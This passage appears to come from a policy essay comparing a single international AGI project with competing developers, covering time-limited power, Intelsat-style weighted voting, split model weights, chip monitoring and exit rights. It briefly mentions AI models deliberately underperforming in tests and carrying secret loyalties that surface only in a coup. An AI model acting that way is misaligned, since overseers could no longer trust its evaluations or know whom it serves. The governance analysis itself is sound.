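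The ranking also depends on how much safer the single project is. Suppose tyranny is worth 0.05, and the project leaves a higher chance of extinction than the table assumes and a correspondingly lower chance of mild lock-in. The project then has to bring the extinction risk below about 10% to rank first at k = 2, and below about 7% under EU. Forethought doubts that centralising would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. If that is right, even a risk-averse person who considered tyranny slightly better than extinction would probably prefer competing developers.

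### Time limits

Imperfect safeguards could change these rankings. Suppose tyranny is valued at −0.5 and safeguards turn some of the single project's risk of tyranny into a risk of mild lock-in. The project would then rank first under EU if its chance of tyranny fell from 12% to below 7.5%, and at k = 2 if it fell to just under 9%. However, safeguards that slow the project down could make extinction more likely. On these figures, reducing the chance of tyranny by one percentage point would offset an increase of about two points in the chance of extinction under either theory.

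One safeguard is to make concentrated power temporary. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws and treaties include reauthorisation clauses, which would require the parties to approve them again after a set time. A temporary world government would be a much better trade-off than a permanent one. If it lasted only until the world had defences against bioweapons, the 5% loss would apply to a tiny part of a long future. EU would favour forming it if the chance of it becoming permanent was below 20%. At k = 2, the limit is about 22%.

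There is some evidence that a dominant country will keep a promise to share power later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US and its allies set up a global satellite network in 1964. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and an American company managed the system. But the agreement was temporary and required the US to convene talks on a permanent one, which began in 1969. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the US had at most 40% of the votes, and the American company had to hand over management by 1979.

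However, the US needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and leading in satellites did not give it the power to disarm its partners. Under Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the project might need nobody's cooperation, so the most important negotiation could take place after one member had become too powerful for the others to bargain with.

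A halt could also have the opposite problem, where everyone keeps the agreement but nobody ends it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who balks at entering cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, especially if those in charge are neither very old nor very ill. He worries about this more under one dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, than among competitors. A reauthorisation clause would make the halt expire by default, but the same people could keep renewing it.

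### Divided authority

The proposed international project would divide authority through votes and physical controls. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. For these, the US would need the support of at least five other founders.

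The requirement for the founders' agreement is essential because without it the US might be able to reach two thirds of the vote alone. Companies could buy some of the equity but would have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23% reserved for later investors, the US would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or just over two thirds. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote share and omits the founders' separate agreement, so it could let the US make every major decision alone, depending on how members counted the shares.

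Intelsat offers some evidence that weighted voting can restrain a dominant member without preventing the organisation from making decisions. According to Forethought, important decisions under the first agreement needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to those of the US, so the US had to win over at least some Europeans. For certain decisions, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

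The plan also includes physical controls, because voting rules would not stop a country from seizing the machines. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Each founder's leaders could also shut down the project's data centres. These controls are meant to deter the US, where half the computing power would be, from taking over once AGI exists. But splitting the encrypted weights gives little protection after someone has unlocked and copied them. According to the proposal, the US might not accept the shutdown switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips, but that could leave much of the project running.

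Another approach is to limit how far one developer can get ahead. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. If development remained competitive, the leading company might have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would make a coup harder but could also put dangerous models within reach of more people. A powerful central project might also stop sharing, since it wouldn't need customers as competing companies do and would share only under a policy its leaders could reverse.

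### Outside verification

These agreements are worth little if members can't check who is training what. MIRI points to the nuclear START treaties and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as precedents for international limits on powerful technology. Chips are promising to monitor because only a few suppliers can make the most advanced ones, though MIRI warns that production could spread. Better algorithms could also allow a secret project to build dangerous AI with fewer chips. The monitoring methods are far from settled. Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 research questions includes how governments could monitor even the chips they know about.

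Finding out whom an AI serves is harder than counting the chips that trained it. Models may deliberately underperform in tests, and a secret loyalty might become apparent only when its beneficiary tried to seize power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* recommends giving strong AI systems to legislatures, other oversight bodies and the press. An AI inspector could read far more classified material than a person, and the government could erase its memory afterwards. But inspectors from the same developer could all share the same secret loyalty. A single project could not supply independent inspectors the way competing developers could.

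Internal rules are a weaker substitute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's board limit AI systems' authority, with stricter oversight as the systems speed up research. These rules might help the board keep control of the AI, but they would not protect the public if the board misused that control.

Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* expects this to fail as a main defence, because an AI working in a classified facility would often know too little to recognise a coup, and governments would press for models that refused fewer orders. The essay also considers it undemocratic for companies to give AI the authority to overrule or expose a government. These are good reasons not to rely on refusals, but refusals could still help, since a coup that needed thousands of AI systems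 to break obvious laws would be harder if many of them declined.

### Rights of exit

Members could also limit a central authority's power by leaving it, without having to overthrow it. Intelsat's 1973 agreement included a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems. Domestic, regional and cable networks later took much of the monopoly's business, and this competition helped bring about its privatisation in 2001.

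For AI, a right to leave and build a rival system would bring back the race that the project was meant to end. The international proposal therefore lets countries stay outside only if they don't train frontier models without permission. In return, they would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and be shut out of all AI-related trade. This arrangement protects against extinction better than an unrestricted right to compete and, unlike a world government, lets countries stay outside, but those countries would depend on the project's members to keep their promises.

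A country's threat to leave an AGI project is most powerful before AGI exists. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips, and could refuse to supply a project that gave them no real control. Once the project had AGI, it might learn to make the chips without them.
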